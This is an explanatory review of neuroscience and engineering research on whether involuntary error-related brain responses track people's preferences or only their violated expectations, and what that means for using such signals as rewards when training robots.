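# Whether involuntary brain responses reveal preferences or only violated expectations

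## What the brain responses are and what counts as a preference

Error-related potentials (ErrPs) are small changes in the human brain's electrical activity that appear within about half a second of a mistake. They occur whether a person makes the mistake or watches another person or a machine make it, and electrodes on the scalp can detect them. Neuroscientists have studied ErrPs since the early 1990s, mostly to learn how people monitor their own actions. Engineers became interested because the response doesn't require anyone to press a button or fill in a form. If a robot reaches for the wrong cup and an observer's brain responds, the robot's software could treat that response as a penalty and learn to avoid the movement.

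This use assumes that the response reflects a person's preferences. But mistakes are usually both unwelcome and unexpected, and a brain response to them could depend on either. An agent that learned to avoid surprising people would not necessarily learn to do what they want.

### Recording the response

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage at the scalp. *A brief introduction to the use of event-related potentials* (Woodman, 2010) explains that when neurons pass signals to one another, ions cross their membranes and create small electric potentials in the surrounding fluid. One neuron's potential is far too weak to detect at the scalp, so about ten million neurons must be active together and lie in roughly the same orientation before an electrode can register anything. EEG measures the timing of brain activity very well because there is no measurable delay between the activity and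 the voltage at the scalp. It is poor at locating the activity, since many arrangements of sources could produce the same pattern of voltage.

An event-related potential is the average EEG response to a repeated event. The ongoing EEG is at least ten times larger than the response to a single event, so researchers repeat the event many times, align the recordings that follow each repetition and average them point by point. Activity unrelated to the event raises the voltage on some trials and lowers it on others, so it cancels out in the average. *Brain responses vary in duration* (2025) illustrates the procedure with the classic oddball experiment, in which people watch a stream of frequent stimuli and respond to a rare target. The averages for the two kinds of stimulus diverge about 350 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, in a positive voltage swing known as the P300.

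For errors, engineers usually plot the average response after errors minus the average after correct actions. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014), a review of the first decade of engineering work, describes the typical curve when a machine misreads a person's command. It has a positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the person sees the outcome, a larger negative peak at about 250 and a larger positive one at about 320. The response is strongest over the fronto-central scalp, on the midline a little forward of the crown. Its likely source is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Brain scans and recordings from inside the skull support this location.

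Those figures are only a guide. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, collected the peaks reported for seven kinds of error and could not settle on a fixed waveform for any of them. Some of the peaks also appear in experiments that don't involve errors. In a task by Ehrlich and Cheng, a person pressed a key to indicate a direction, and a robot turned its head either that way or another way. The difference curve consisted mainly of a negative peak at 200 milliseconds and a positive one at 300, a pair that also appears in the oddball experiment. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues caution that not every peak in such a curve necessarily reflects error processing. They suggest that engineers accept the uncertainty because the exact meaning of the peaks is irrelevant to their applications. That is reasonable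 when the response is used to cancel a mistyped letter, but harder to defend when it is used to define good behaviour.

A closely related response is the feedback-related negativity, a dip in voltage about 250 milliseconds after people learn how their choice turned out. Psychologists study it with gambling and guessing games, where they can control the size of a win and how likely it seemed. Much of the evidence on what such responses mean therefore comes from people receiving money or points. We can apply it to people watching robots only with some caution, because it is still unclear how far the two responses share a mechanism.

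Researchers call the ErrP involuntary because people produce it without having to decide to or learn how. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes ErrPs as "automatically and involuntarily generated", and *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) says they occur "unwittingly". By contrast, users produce some other brain signals on purpose, for example by imagining a hand movement to steer a cursor.

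The person's state of mind still affects the response. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the response tends to be smaller when people only monitor a device than when they control it. In two of the robot studies that Achanccaray and colleagues review, demanding mental arithmetic and boredom each reduced the response. So a weak response can mean that the person was distracted rather than satisfied.

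### From a brain response to a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Someone must either write the rule that produces the number, which is difficult for many tasks, or supply the numbers by hand. *Evaluating robotic actions* (2025), a study of robot-assisted surgery, points out that asking physicians to label a robot's movements adds to their already heavy workload. Involuntary brain responses seem to offer a way around both problems.

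Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. Their decoder, a small neural network, takes two seconds of EEG and returns a probability p that the person has just perceived an error. They trained it on public recordings of twelve people who had watched a real robot, labelled "error" or "non-error", and tested it on people whose data they had left out. It classified between 70 and 90% of responses correctly for most people, but barely beat chance for some. The neural reward is 1 − p, so a movement earns less when the decoder gives a higher probability of error. The program multiplies this reward by a weight and adds it to a simple task reward, made up of a bonus for success and a penalty for collisions. The arm learns from the sum. Late in training, arms with the neural reward succeeded in 39% of attempts on average, compared with none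 for arms with the task reward alone and 54% for arms with a detailed hand-written reward.

The signal is useful for learning, but it may not measure what people want. Kim and colleagues call it evaluative and argue that an agent can infer unspoken preferences from it, such as a liking for a wide berth around obstacles. However, no participant watched this arm or ranked one of its paths above another. The EEG was replayed from older recordings, in which the label "error" marked robot actions that "violated expected behavior". The decoder learned to distinguish responses to those actions from responses to the rest.

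The best weight for the signal is also unsettled. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings with a similar arm but set the reward at 0.5 − p, so it becomes a penalty when an error is more likely than not. Success rose from 22% with the task reward alone to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5, where the arm collided less but rarely completed the task. The pick-and-place study got its best results at 0.7, the highest weight tested.

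### Expectation, preference and endorsed evaluation

An expectation is a belief about what will happen. It can turn out to be right or wrong, and a person can expect something without liking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". They concern value rather than fact. They are subjective because they belong to somebody, so "she prefers tea" differs from "tea is better". They are comparative because they rank one thing against another, which simply wanting tea does not.

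People can have preferences they never state. They can also have preferences formed on a whim or in ignorance, which they would give up if they reconsidered. An endorsed evaluation is a judgement that a person makes after reflection and would stand by.

An exam can illustrate the difference between an expectation, a preference and an endorsed evaluation. A student who has barely studied statistics expects to fail but wants to pass, and she passes through lucky guesses. A week later, she looks at the advanced course that builds on this one and concludes that failing and having to retake the course would have served her better. Her endorsed evaluation now favours the fail she expected, but for reasons unrelated to that expectation. Her brain response in the half second after she read the grade could not have reflected that week of thinking. It could at most have reflected her expectation, her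 preference at the time and any conclusions she had already reached.

*Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) discusses a study by Villano and colleagues of university students' grade expectations. Students were more likely to revise their expectations after a grade that was better than expected than after one that was worse. The gap between the expected and actual grades drove the revision, and that gap is easy to write down.

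### A one-step formula

The simplest way to relate an outcome to an expectation is to subtract:

**signal = r − V**

Here r is how good the outcome is for the person and V is how good they expected it to be. Learning theorists call the result a reward prediction error. The formula is "one-step" because it leaves out any rewards that may follow the outcome.

Much of the evidence that brains compute something like this comes from recordings of dopamine neurons in animals. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013), most dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when food or drink is better than predicted and less when it is worse. They do not respond to a fully predicted reward. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (2017) describes prediction errors as teaching signals, in the sense that an animal learns from a reward only if it is unexpected. Once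 V is right, no error remains, and the signal falls to zero however good or bad r is.

If −1 stands for a bad outcome, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a very good one, four exam results have the following values.

| Result | r | V | Signed signal (r − V) | Unsigned signal (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fail, as expected | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A good grade, when the student expected the top one | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
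| The top grade, when she expected something neutral | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A fail, when she expected something neutral | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The disappointing good grade is 1.5 points better for the student than the expected fail, and she would readily choose it. Yet the signed signal is −0.5 for the good grade and 0 for the fail, so ranking the outcomes by this signal would put the fail first. The order is reversed because the signal measures how far each outcome is from what she expected, and her two expectations were far apart.

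The unsigned signal has a different problem, which is that it equals 1 for both the unexpected top grade and the unexpected fail, so it cannot separate the best result in the table from the worst. *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* (2020) describes signed prediction errors as encoding value and unsigned ones as encoding salience. That description is fair as long as the expectation stays fixed. If V is the same for every outcome being compared, r − V ranks the outcomes just as r does. The two unexpected results in the table have the same V, and the signed signal is higher for the top grade than for the fail. An experiment that holds expectations constant can therefore make a prediction error look like a measure of preference.

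Feelings also depend partly on expectation. *A link between age, affect, and predictions* (2022) describes gambling experiments in which people's ratings of their own happiness rose after positive prediction errors and fell after negative ones. *Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors* (Villano and Heller, 2024) cites computational work in which both the surprise and the outcome drive emotional responses. A student can be disappointed by a good grade and still prefer it to a fail.

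The formula measures surprise only when something of value is at stake. If the university prints the grade in green instead of the usual black, the student may be startled even though r still equals V and the formula gives zero. This limitation matters for robots because a robot that takes an odd but harmless route might startle an observer in the same way. The unsigned difference between r and V therefore captures only part of surprise in the broad sense.

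### Three readings of the response

Researchers have proposed, or taken for granted, three accounts of what the brain response follows.

On the surprise reading, the brain response depends only on surprise. *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2016) attributes this view to the prediction of response-outcome model, which holds that activity in the medial frontal cortex depends on whether an outcome violates expectations, not on whether it is good or bad. The unexpected top grade and the unexpected fail should then produce equally large responses.

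Gu and colleagues contrast that model with reinforcement learning theory, the source of the common interpretation that the feedback-related negativity is a response to worse-than-expected outcomes. According to *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* (2021), the negativity grows the further an outcome falls below expectation and shrinks the further it rises above. The unexpected fail should therefore produce a large response and the unexpected top grade a small one. The good grade that disappoints should also produce some response.

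On the preference reading, the brain responds when an outcome departs from what the person wants. Engineers who call ErrPs evaluative are right only if something like this is true. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues come close to this reading when they write that ErrPs carry information specific to the individual, and that they can be present even where correct behaviour is relative and a reward function is hard to define. This reading differs from the other two when the student fails as she expected. It predicts a response because she did not want to fail, while the other two predict none because the result matched her expectation.

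With enough data, statistics can help separate the accounts. *Altered Reward Processing in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* (2025) enters both the size of the prediction error and the valence of the feedback into one model of the feedback-related negativity. If the response grows with the size of the error for good and bad feedback alike, it tracks surprise. If the effect of size depends on whether the feedback was good or bad, the response distinguishes outcomes that are better than expected from those that are worse. The response could also be a mixture, since the waveform has several peaks that may track different things.

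Most robot experiments cannot show which reading is true, because the robot's mistakes are both rarer than its correct actions and unwanted. Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed thirteen articles with average detection accuracies between 54 and 87.2%. In most of them, the robot made programmed mistakes at random on 20 to 35% of trials. All three readings predict a larger response to such mistakes, so a decoder can separate them from correct actions very well whichever reading is true. Making mistakes more common helps a little. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite experiments with error rates of 40 and 50% in which the response shrank but did not disappear, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. Expectancy could still explain the response, because a person who has just told a robot to turn left may well expect it to turn left, however often it has turned right before.

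## Experiments that separate unexpected events from unwanted ones

To find out whether a brain response follows surprise or valence, an experimenter needs unexpected good outcomes and expected bad ones. Ordinary error experiments produce very few of either, because errors are rare in them. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2022) point out in *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* that a theory that the brain responds to bad outcomes can therefore fit the data well even if the brain responds only to unexpected ones.

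The same problem affects calibration data, the labelled recordings that engineers use to train a decoder. In *Evidence for a general performance-monitoring system in the human brain*, Zubarev and Parkkonen (2018) built an interface that read people's choices from their brain activity, and programmed it to misreport those choices in 15% of trials. Participants judged 18.6% of its selections to be wrong, including both the planned errors and its genuine mistakes. In most of the robot studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, errors were somewhat more common but still in the minority.

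Suppose an observer has learned that a machine is right 85% of the time. If a correct action counts as 1 and an error as 0, she expects 0.85. An error differs from that expectation by 0.85 and a correct action by only 0.15, so the error is both unwanted and nearly six times as surprising. The decoder receives a label for each trial but no information about why correct and error trials differ.

Engineers often train a classifier on equal numbers of errors and correct actions, as Zubarev and Parkkonen did by discarding the surplus trials. This stops the classifier from favouring the more common label, but it doesn't separate unexpected events from unwanted ones, because the participant formed her expectations from all the trials, including the discarded ones.

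### Making errors common

The obvious way to separate unexpected events from unwanted ones is to make errors at least as frequent as correct actions. *Modulators of the Processing of Own and Observed Actions* (Albrecht, 2022), a dissertation on how people monitor their own and others' actions, reviews several attempts to do this, and their results disagree.

Wang and colleagues (2015) recorded brain activity in people watching someone else perform a task. Errors produced a larger negative wave than correct responses when half of the responses were wrong, but the difference disappeared when 80% were wrong. If the wave depended only on surprise, the difference should have reversed, because correct responses were now rarer than errors. The result fits better with the idea that only worse-than-expected outcomes enlarge the wave. On the scale above, an error falls 0.5 short of expectation when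 half of the responses are wrong and only 0.2 short when 80% are.

Pezzetta and colleagues (2018), by contrast, found that errors produced the larger response even when 70% of the grasping movements participants watched in virtual reality went wrong. The participants may still have expected the movements to succeed, so this is weaker evidence for valence than it looks. They had spent their lives watching people grasp things successfully, and an hour in a laboratory may not have changed that expectation. Albrecht favours this explanation, and notes that when Schiffer and colleagues (2014) used knot-tying, which was new to their participants, brain activity did depend on which outcomes people had seen in training.

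Expectations can also differ from actual frequencies because people are optimistic. Oliveira and colleagues (2007) asked participants to judge whether their answers were correct before giving them feedback. Just under half of the answers were wrong, but participants overestimated how well they were doing. Their brain responses depended on whether the feedback matched their prediction, and the researchers detected no effect of whether it was good or bad. Learning that an answer was unexpectedly right produced much the same response as learning that one was unexpectedly wrong.

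Optimism complicates any experiment that makes good and bad outcomes equally common. If people expect things to go their way, bad outcomes will surprise them more, so a larger response to those outcomes could still be a response to surprise. The experimenter therefore has to measure what people expect as well as set the error rate at 50%.

### The shell game

Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, changed people's expectations while keeping the error rate fixed. They analysed recordings from 33 people who watched a simulated player called Daniel, whom they believed to be a real man, play a shell game. A ball lay under one of two shells, the shells changed places two to four times, and Daniel used a joystick to guess which shell hid the ball. The observers had a view from above and could see the ball throughout.

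In half the blocks, the ball switched shells during one of the rotations. The experimenters told the observers that Daniel could almost never see the switch. Observers should therefore expect him to choose the wrong shell after a switch and be surprised when he chooses correctly. In every condition, Daniel was right exactly half the time.

Kobza and Bellebaum (2013) had used an easier version of the game and found a larger response when a tricked player chose correctly than when he chose wrongly. That seems to favour surprise, but observers might instead have put themselves in the player's place and responded to what he would see as a mistake. A tricked player who points at the ball has not chosen the shell he should have been following.

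To test this, the 2020 study added trials in which each rotation took 255 milliseconds instead of 850. The experimenters explained that the player would have to guess more often at this speed. Faster shells should weaken the observers' expectations without changing which choice is a mistake, or from whose point of view. A response to Daniel's mistakes should therefore be the same at both speeds, while a response to surprise should shrink in the fast trials.

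On 48 of the 468 trials, the game stopped before Daniel chose and the observers had to predict his choice. They predicted a correct choice more often when he had not been tricked, by about 35 percentage points in the slow trials and about 15 in the fast trials. The manipulation had therefore changed at least the expectations that observers could report.

Albrecht and Bellebaum had predicted that a negative brain wave between 250 and 420 milliseconds after the choice would be larger for unexpected choices, but it wasn't. The wave was larger for wrong choices than for correct ones, but only in the fast trials, and the trick had no detectable effect on this difference. The researchers then noticed what looked like an effect in an earlier wave, which peaked on average at 159 milliseconds.

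That early wave was larger when observers expected the choice less (p = 0.034, partial eta squared = 0.02). Expectation explained about 2% of the variation that the other factors did not explain. The pattern reversed in the fast trials, where correct choices produced the larger response when there was no trick, although observers had mildly expected them. Albrecht and Bellebaum suggest that observers were implicitly comparing fast trials with slow ones, which is possible, but they proposed this after seeing the result. They also advise caution about the early wave because they had not planned to study it. On its own, this experiment is weak evidence for the surprise reading, and the later wave does not support that reading.

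The follow-up is more persuasive. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2021), in *Disentangling effects of expectancy, accuracy, and empathy*, used the slow game again and mixed trick and no-trick trials at random. They analysed the predictions of 102 people, about half of whom came from an earlier study by the same group. When the game stopped to ask for a prediction, observers predicted a correct choice in 80% of no-trick trials and 29% of trick trials.

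The researchers then estimated what each observer expected on every trial. For each person and each condition, they fitted a straight line:

**E = b₀ + b₁ × t**

Here t is the trial number, E is the estimated expectation, in per cent, that the player will choose correctly, and b₀ and b₁ are the line's starting point and slope. The slope allows for expectations that drift during the session. The expectancy of a choice is E if it is correct and 100 − E if it is wrong. When E is 80, a correct choice has an expectancy of 80 and a wrong one has an expectancy of 20.

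This time, the wave between 250 and 420 milliseconds grew more negative as the choice became less expected (p < 0.001), as the surprise interpretation predicts. Adding the accuracy of the choice to a statistical model that already contained expectancy did not significantly improve its fit (p = 0.123), and neither did adding whether a trick was present (p = 0.661).

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the expectancy effect was tiny. Albrecht's dissertation, which reprints the full study, gives a partial eta squared below 0.001, meaning that expectancy explained less than a thousandth of the remaining variation. This doesn't show that expectancy is unimportant, because single EEG trials are so noisy that even a real influence will explain very little of their variation. Second, the same noise could hide an effect of accuracy. The experiment didn't detect one (p =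 0.123), but that doesn't show that none exists. In a separate analysis by condition, errors produced slightly more negative waves overall, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.062).

The more serious reason is that the observers neither won nor lost anything when Daniel chose the wrong shell, so they had little cause to prefer one choice to the other. Their task was to predict his choice. Albrecht acknowledges that valence and expectancy may even have been the same thing for these observers, because an unpredicted choice meant that their own prediction was wrong. The shell game shows that surprise can produce a response to observed actions when preferences are mostly absent, but it cannot show how people respond when they care about the outcome, as when someone watches a robot carry her own dinner.

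### A model in which any failed prediction counts

The shell-game studies are based on the predicted response-outcome model, which Alexander and Brown presented in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor* (2011) and which Gu and colleagues linked to the surprise reading. The model describes the medial prefrontal cortex, the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Alexander and Brown use the term to include the anterior cingulate cortex, the likely source of the ErrP.

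According to the model, this region learns which outcomes tend to follow which actions and becomes active in anticipation of them. A predicted outcome suppresses this activity when it arrives, so if it fails to arrive, the unsuppressed activity produces a larger negative wave at the scalp.

A simplified calculation shows how this differs from a signed prediction error. It measures how much of the prediction for each possible outcome went unfulfilled. If an observer gives a correct action a probability of 0.8 and an error 0.2, seeing an error leaves 0.8 unfulfilled and seeing a correct action leaves 0.2. If the machine starts to fail most of the time and she swaps her predictions, seeing a correct action leaves 0.8 unfulfilled. The calculation doesn't take into account that one of the outcomes is bad.

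The first simulations covered the consequences of a person's own actions. *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction* extends the model to events that do not depend on what the person does, since the same region also responds to novel stimuli and to pain. This extension matters here because someone watching a robot is usually not controlling it.

Two experiments fit the model particularly well. In the first, Ferdinand and colleagues (2012) asked people to estimate a time interval and adjusted the scoring so that 20% of the feedback was positive, 20% negative and 60% in between. The feedback-related negativity was about the same size after positive and negative feedback, and larger after either than after the more common intermediate feedback. But the P300, a later positive wave, was larger after positive feedback.

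The other experiment, from the review by Vidal and colleagues, concerns a negative wave that peaks about 100 milliseconds after people make an error. A smaller version of the wave follows correct responses, although most theories predict that it should not. Participants responded with one hand on 80% of trials and with the other on 20%. On the rare trials, the wave after correct responses was considerably larger and the wave after errors was slightly smaller, so the two no longer differed significantly. The model can account for this because a correct response with the rarely used hand is itself improbable.

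This result also shows a weakness in the difference curves that engineers usually plot for ErrPs. On the rare trials, the curve would be nearly flat even though the brain had responded to both outcomes. An engineer who looked only at the curve might conclude that the brain had stopped monitoring the action.

Other evidence goes against the model. Albrecht describes a study by Chase and colleagues (2011) in which rare negative feedback produced the largest feedback-related negativity, while frequent feedback produced a similar response whether it was positive or negative. She notes that this pattern fits a signed prediction error better than an unsigned one.

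### Withholding rewards and withholding pain

In most feedback experiments, the bad outcome is the absence of a good one, such as winning no money or no point. This makes it hard to tell whether the brain responds because the outcome is bad or because something failed to happen. Experiments that use pain can separate the two, because the absence of pain is a good outcome.

Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013) compared the omission of a reward with the omission of a painful electric shock. A signed prediction error should have opposite signs in the two cases, because a missing reward is worse than expected and a missing shock is better. But both omissions are less salient than the expected event, which would have drawn attention.

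| What happens | If the wave follows value | If the wave follows salience | What Talmi and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expected reward does not arrive | More negative | More negative | More negative |
| An expected shock does not arrive | Less negative | More negative | More negative |

Both omissions made the wave more negative, and Talmi and colleagues concluded that the wave reflects salience rather than value. This is a serious problem for the idea that the wave indicates what people want, because people don't want to be shocked.

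The result also does not fully support the simplest version of the surprise reading, in which the signal ignores direction. Such a signal would be the same for an unexpected shock and an unexpected reprieve. The wave differed depending on whether an event occurred or was omitted, so it seems to have a sign, but the sign reflects whether the outcome was more or less attention-grabbing than the person expected.

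Heydari and Holroyd (2016) found the opposite in a similar experiment. Their participants explored a virtual T-shaped maze, where feedback showed whether they would receive money in one condition and whether they would receive a small shock in the other. In both conditions, the wave was more positive when the feedback signaled the better outcome, which was money in the first and no shock in the second.

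Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. There is evidence that value is the main influence on the feedback-related negativity when people act to obtain an outcome, while a weaker and earlier response to salience occurs whether they are active or passive. The two responses overlap, so the wave in a given experiment could mainly reflect either one. *Temporal dissociation of salience and prediction error responses* also finds that they differ in timing. In that experiment, researchers matched pleasant and unpleasant tastes for how strongly people liked or disliked them, showed people cues for the tastes, and then either delivered or withheld them.

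If this account is right, it matters why someone is watching a robot. A person who has given the robot an instruction and is waiting for the result resembles the active participants, whereas a person who has watched several hundred arbitrary movements during a calibration session is closer to a passive participant, and her responses may reflect salience more.

### Training a decoder on errors and testing it on surprise

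All of these experiments compare the average height of a wave between conditions. Zubarev and Parkkonen asked what else a classifier will recognise if it learns to recognise errors, which is closer to the engineer's question.

Fourteen people had their brain activity recorded with EEG and with magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They chose between pairs of unfamiliar letters by looking at them, and the interface displayed the choice it had read from their brain activity. Each letter had a fixed 80, 66, 33 or 20% chance of earning a point. Over 360 trials, most people learned which letters were better. In a second task, they chose by lifting a finger under time pressure and received no feedback.

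This gave the researchers four contrasts. Two concerned errors. One compared a person's own wrong choices with correct ones, and the other compared the interface's wrong selections with correct ones. The third concerned surprise and used only trials that earned no point. It compared trials in which the person had chosen the better letter, and so had reason to expect a point, with trials in which the person had less reason to expect one. The fourth concerned valence and compared good feedback with bad after balancing how surprising each was.

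A classifier trained on one contrast was then tested on trials from another. Its score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen trial from one class above a randomly chosen trial from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Contrasts between which the classifier transferred | Best average AUC | Significantly above chance? |
|---|---|---|
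| Own errors and interface errors | 0.565 | Yes |
| Own errors and surprise | 0.558 | Yes |
| Interface errors and surprise | 0.554 | Yes, narrowly |
| Own errors and valence | 0.540 | No |
| Interface errors and valence | 0.540 | No |

The third and fifth rows bear most directly on neural rewards, because interface errors are the closest thing in the experiment to a robot's mistakes. A classifier trained to recognise these errors could also recognise surprising losses, though only slightly, and it did not reliably distinguish good feedback from bad. On its face, this suggests that a decoder trained on a machine's errors learns more about surprise than about valence.

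The evidence is weak, however. An AUC of 0.554 is barely better than guessing and only slightly higher than the 0.540 that counts as a failure. Zubarev and Parkkonen warn that a failed transfer does not prove that two contrasts involve different brain sources, because background noise also affects whether a classifier transfers.

The surprise contrast is also limited because every trial in it was a loss, so the more surprising outcomes were also further below expectation. If a point is worth 1, losing after choosing the 80% letter gives a signed prediction error of −0.8, while losing after choosing the 20% letter gives −0.2. Both the unsigned and the signed accounts therefore predict successful transfer between errors and surprising losses. Distinguishing them would require surprising wins, but Zubarev and Parkkonen had too few trials in which participants won after choosing a letter that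 usually lost.

The recordings also contained information about whether an outcome was good. A classifier trained and tested on the valence contrast alone, with surprise balanced between the two classes, reached an AUC of 0.61. The classifiers trained on errors did not appear to use this information.

### Evidence for a separate response to valence

The largest body of evidence for valence comes from a meta-analysis by Sambrook and Goslin. They measured the published waveforms directly and averaged them across studies, rather than relying on the reported effect sizes, which depended on each team's choice of time window and electrode.

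A simple equation shows what they were looking for. Let s be the size of a prediction error, and let v be +1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one. The height of the wave could depend on both:

**height = b × s + a × v × s**

As s grows, the wave's height changes at a rate of b + a for good outcomes and b − a for bad ones. If the brain ignored valence, a would be zero and the height would change in the same direction for both. If it computed only a signed prediction error, b would be zero and the height would change in opposite directions for good and bad outcomes.

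Sambrook and Goslin found evidence that brain responses reflect both whether an outcome is better or worse than expected and how surprising it is. The feedback-related negativity varied with the size and likelihood of rewards as a signed prediction error would. Much of the rest of the waveform showed effects in the same direction for good and bad outcomes. *Mediofrontal event-related potentials in response to positive, negative and unsigned prediction errors* reports a compatible result from a single experiment that separated an outcome's value from its salience. Activity over the middle of the frontal scalp between 275 and 310 milliseconds was sensitive to the value of better-than-expected outcomes.

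Hoy et al. offer a different explanation of why the wave looks signed. They modelled the EEG of individual trials in a timing task that varied the valence, size and probability of outcomes separately. They first saw an effect of signed value, then one of unsigned size, then a late response to the outcome's probability. But when they analysed wins and losses separately, they found that the signed effect was a by-product of two overlapping responses. A negative response over the front of the head grew with the size of the error after losses, while a positive response further back grew with the size of the error after wins. An electrode that picks up both will record a wave that falls after large losses and rises after large wins, as if a single source were computing r − V.

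Whether there is one signed response or two unsigned ones matters a great deal for a theory of the brain, but less for a decoder. If one response follows losses and the other follows wins, a classifier with electrodes over both areas could learn to tell which has happened. But Hoy et al. do undermine the practice of treating the height of one wave at one electrode as a measure of how good an outcome was.

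#### Observers with something at stake

The shell-game observers had no reason to care who won, but observers in other experiments did, and they responded differently. Marco-Pallarés and colleagues (2010) studied people who watched someone else gamble. When the observers profited from the other person's losses, the negative wave that normally follows a bad outcome appeared after that person's gains.

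This is hard to explain if the response only registers other people's mistakes. It is the clearest sign in this literature that an observer's own interests can determine which outcomes produce the wave. Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2009) found something similar in brain scans of people watching penalty shots. Part of the cingulate cortex responded more strongly to a friend's errors than to a foe's. But De Bruijn and von Rhein (2012) found no difference in the brain response to observed errors between cooperative and competitive settings.

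A defender of the surprise reading could again appeal to optimism. If observers half-expect the outcomes that suit them, a rival's win is a small surprise as well as a disappointment. A version of the shell game that paid observers could test this. In half of the blocks, they would earn money whenever Daniel chose the wrong shell, and in the other half, whenever he chose the right one. They would predict his choices throughout. If the response still depended on their earnings after controlling for their predictions, surprise could not fully explain it.

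#### Large and small mistakes at the piano

Albrecht's dissertation also reports two experiments in which surprise alone did not seem to explain the brain response. In the first, 21 pianists learned six short pieces, then played each ten times at a slightly uncomfortable speed. The analysis compared correct notes with small errors, one key away from the right note, and large errors, two keys away. The brain response was larger for small errors than for correct notes, and largest for large errors. The kind of error predicted the response better than the error's frequency or the note's difficulty, which were the best available stand-ins for what the pianists expected.

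In the second experiment, 23 pianists watched silent videos of these performances and counted the errors. Their brains responded more to errors than to correct notes, but large errors had no more effect than small ones. The frequency of each type of event predicted the response just as well as the type itself. Surprise was therefore enough to explain the observers' responses, but apparently not the players'.

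Maier and Steinhauser (2016) had already found a comparable effect in a laboratory task. Participants had to respond to a target and ignore distracting symbols beside it, and sometimes they failed at both. These double errors produced a larger brain response than single errors, even when the two were equally common.

Albrecht suggests that the brain region behind these responses signals a need to adapt. Whether a prediction or an action needs to change depends on the task. A pianist who lands two keys away from the one she intended has to move her hand further to reach the next note in time, while someone watching the video only has to correct their expectations.

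The suggestion is speculative, but it points to an ambiguity in the piano results. Larger errors were worse, but they also needed larger corrections. The response may have depended on the movement the pianist had to make next, which would make it weak evidence of how much she minded the mistake. An observer who cannot correct a robot would lack that part of the response.

### Which components and tasks favour which reading

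The evidence best supports the surprise interpretation when people watch with nothing to gain or lose. In the larger shell-game study, the evidence that expectancy accounted for the wave between 250 and 420 milliseconds was about as strong as the available data could provide. The pianists who watched videos responded no more to large errors than to small ones. Passive calibration sessions, in which people watch a robot make programmed mistakes that have no consequences for them, resemble these conditions.

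The evidence for signed prediction errors is stronger when people act for a reward or stand to win or lose money on someone else's result. It comes mainly from the feedback-related negativity and the positive response that overlaps with it, roughly a quarter to a third of a second after the outcome. Even here, the pain experiments conflict, and parts of the waveform before and after this period vary with size or salience regardless of valence.

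The strict claim that involuntary brain responses reveal preferences has the least support. It requires a response to bad outcomes that people fully expect, and few experiments have produced such outcomes. The virtual grasping study comes closest, with errors on 70% of trials, but it did not establish that participants had stopped expecting the grasps to succeed. Most of the evidence for valence comes from outcomes that were both unwanted and at least somewhat unexpected, and a signed prediction error would explain that evidence equally well.

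A decoder can detect more than surprise. Zubarev and Parkkonen's classifier distinguished good feedback from bad after they had balanced the two for surprise, though not very accurately. An engineer building a decoder for valence would need calibration data that is also balanced for surprise, including unexpected successes and expected failures.

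## Experiments on whether the signal follows a person's own standards

Everybody would rank most of the outcomes in the experiments so far the same way, such as preferring to win a point or judging a wrong note worse than a right one. Engineers hope the brain response can show what a particular person prefers, even when someone else would prefer the opposite. A good test would vary what people want while keeping what they expect the same, and it would need a separate way of finding out what they want.

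### A cursor that learned from its observers

In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) showed 19 people a cursor that jumped between the nodes of a four-by-four grid with a red target node in one corner. The cursor could jump to any neighbouring node, in up to eight directions, and at first its jumps were random. After every jump, participants pressed one key if the move was acceptable for reaching the target and another if it was not. The computer logged these key presses but did not use them to steer the cursor.

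An electrode over the front of the head recorded a peak about 180 milliseconds after each jump, and the peak's height changed steadily with the angle between the jump and the direction of the target. A straight line fitted to the angle explained a third of the variation in the peak's height. The relationship flattened out for the worst moves, and the three groups of jumps with the largest angles did not differ significantly from one another. The decoder relied mainly on signals from the medial prefrontal cortex, the region that Alexander and Brown's model describes.

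Each participant watched 600 random cursor jumps. A decoder learned from their brain responses to distinguish jumps straight towards the target from jumps at least 135 degrees off course. For 16 of the participants, whenever the decoder then classified the response to a jump as "correct", the program made the cursor more likely to move in that direction again. The participants did not know they had any influence.

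| Grid | Median jumps, moving at random | Median jumps, using brain responses | Median jumps, with perfect knowledge of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

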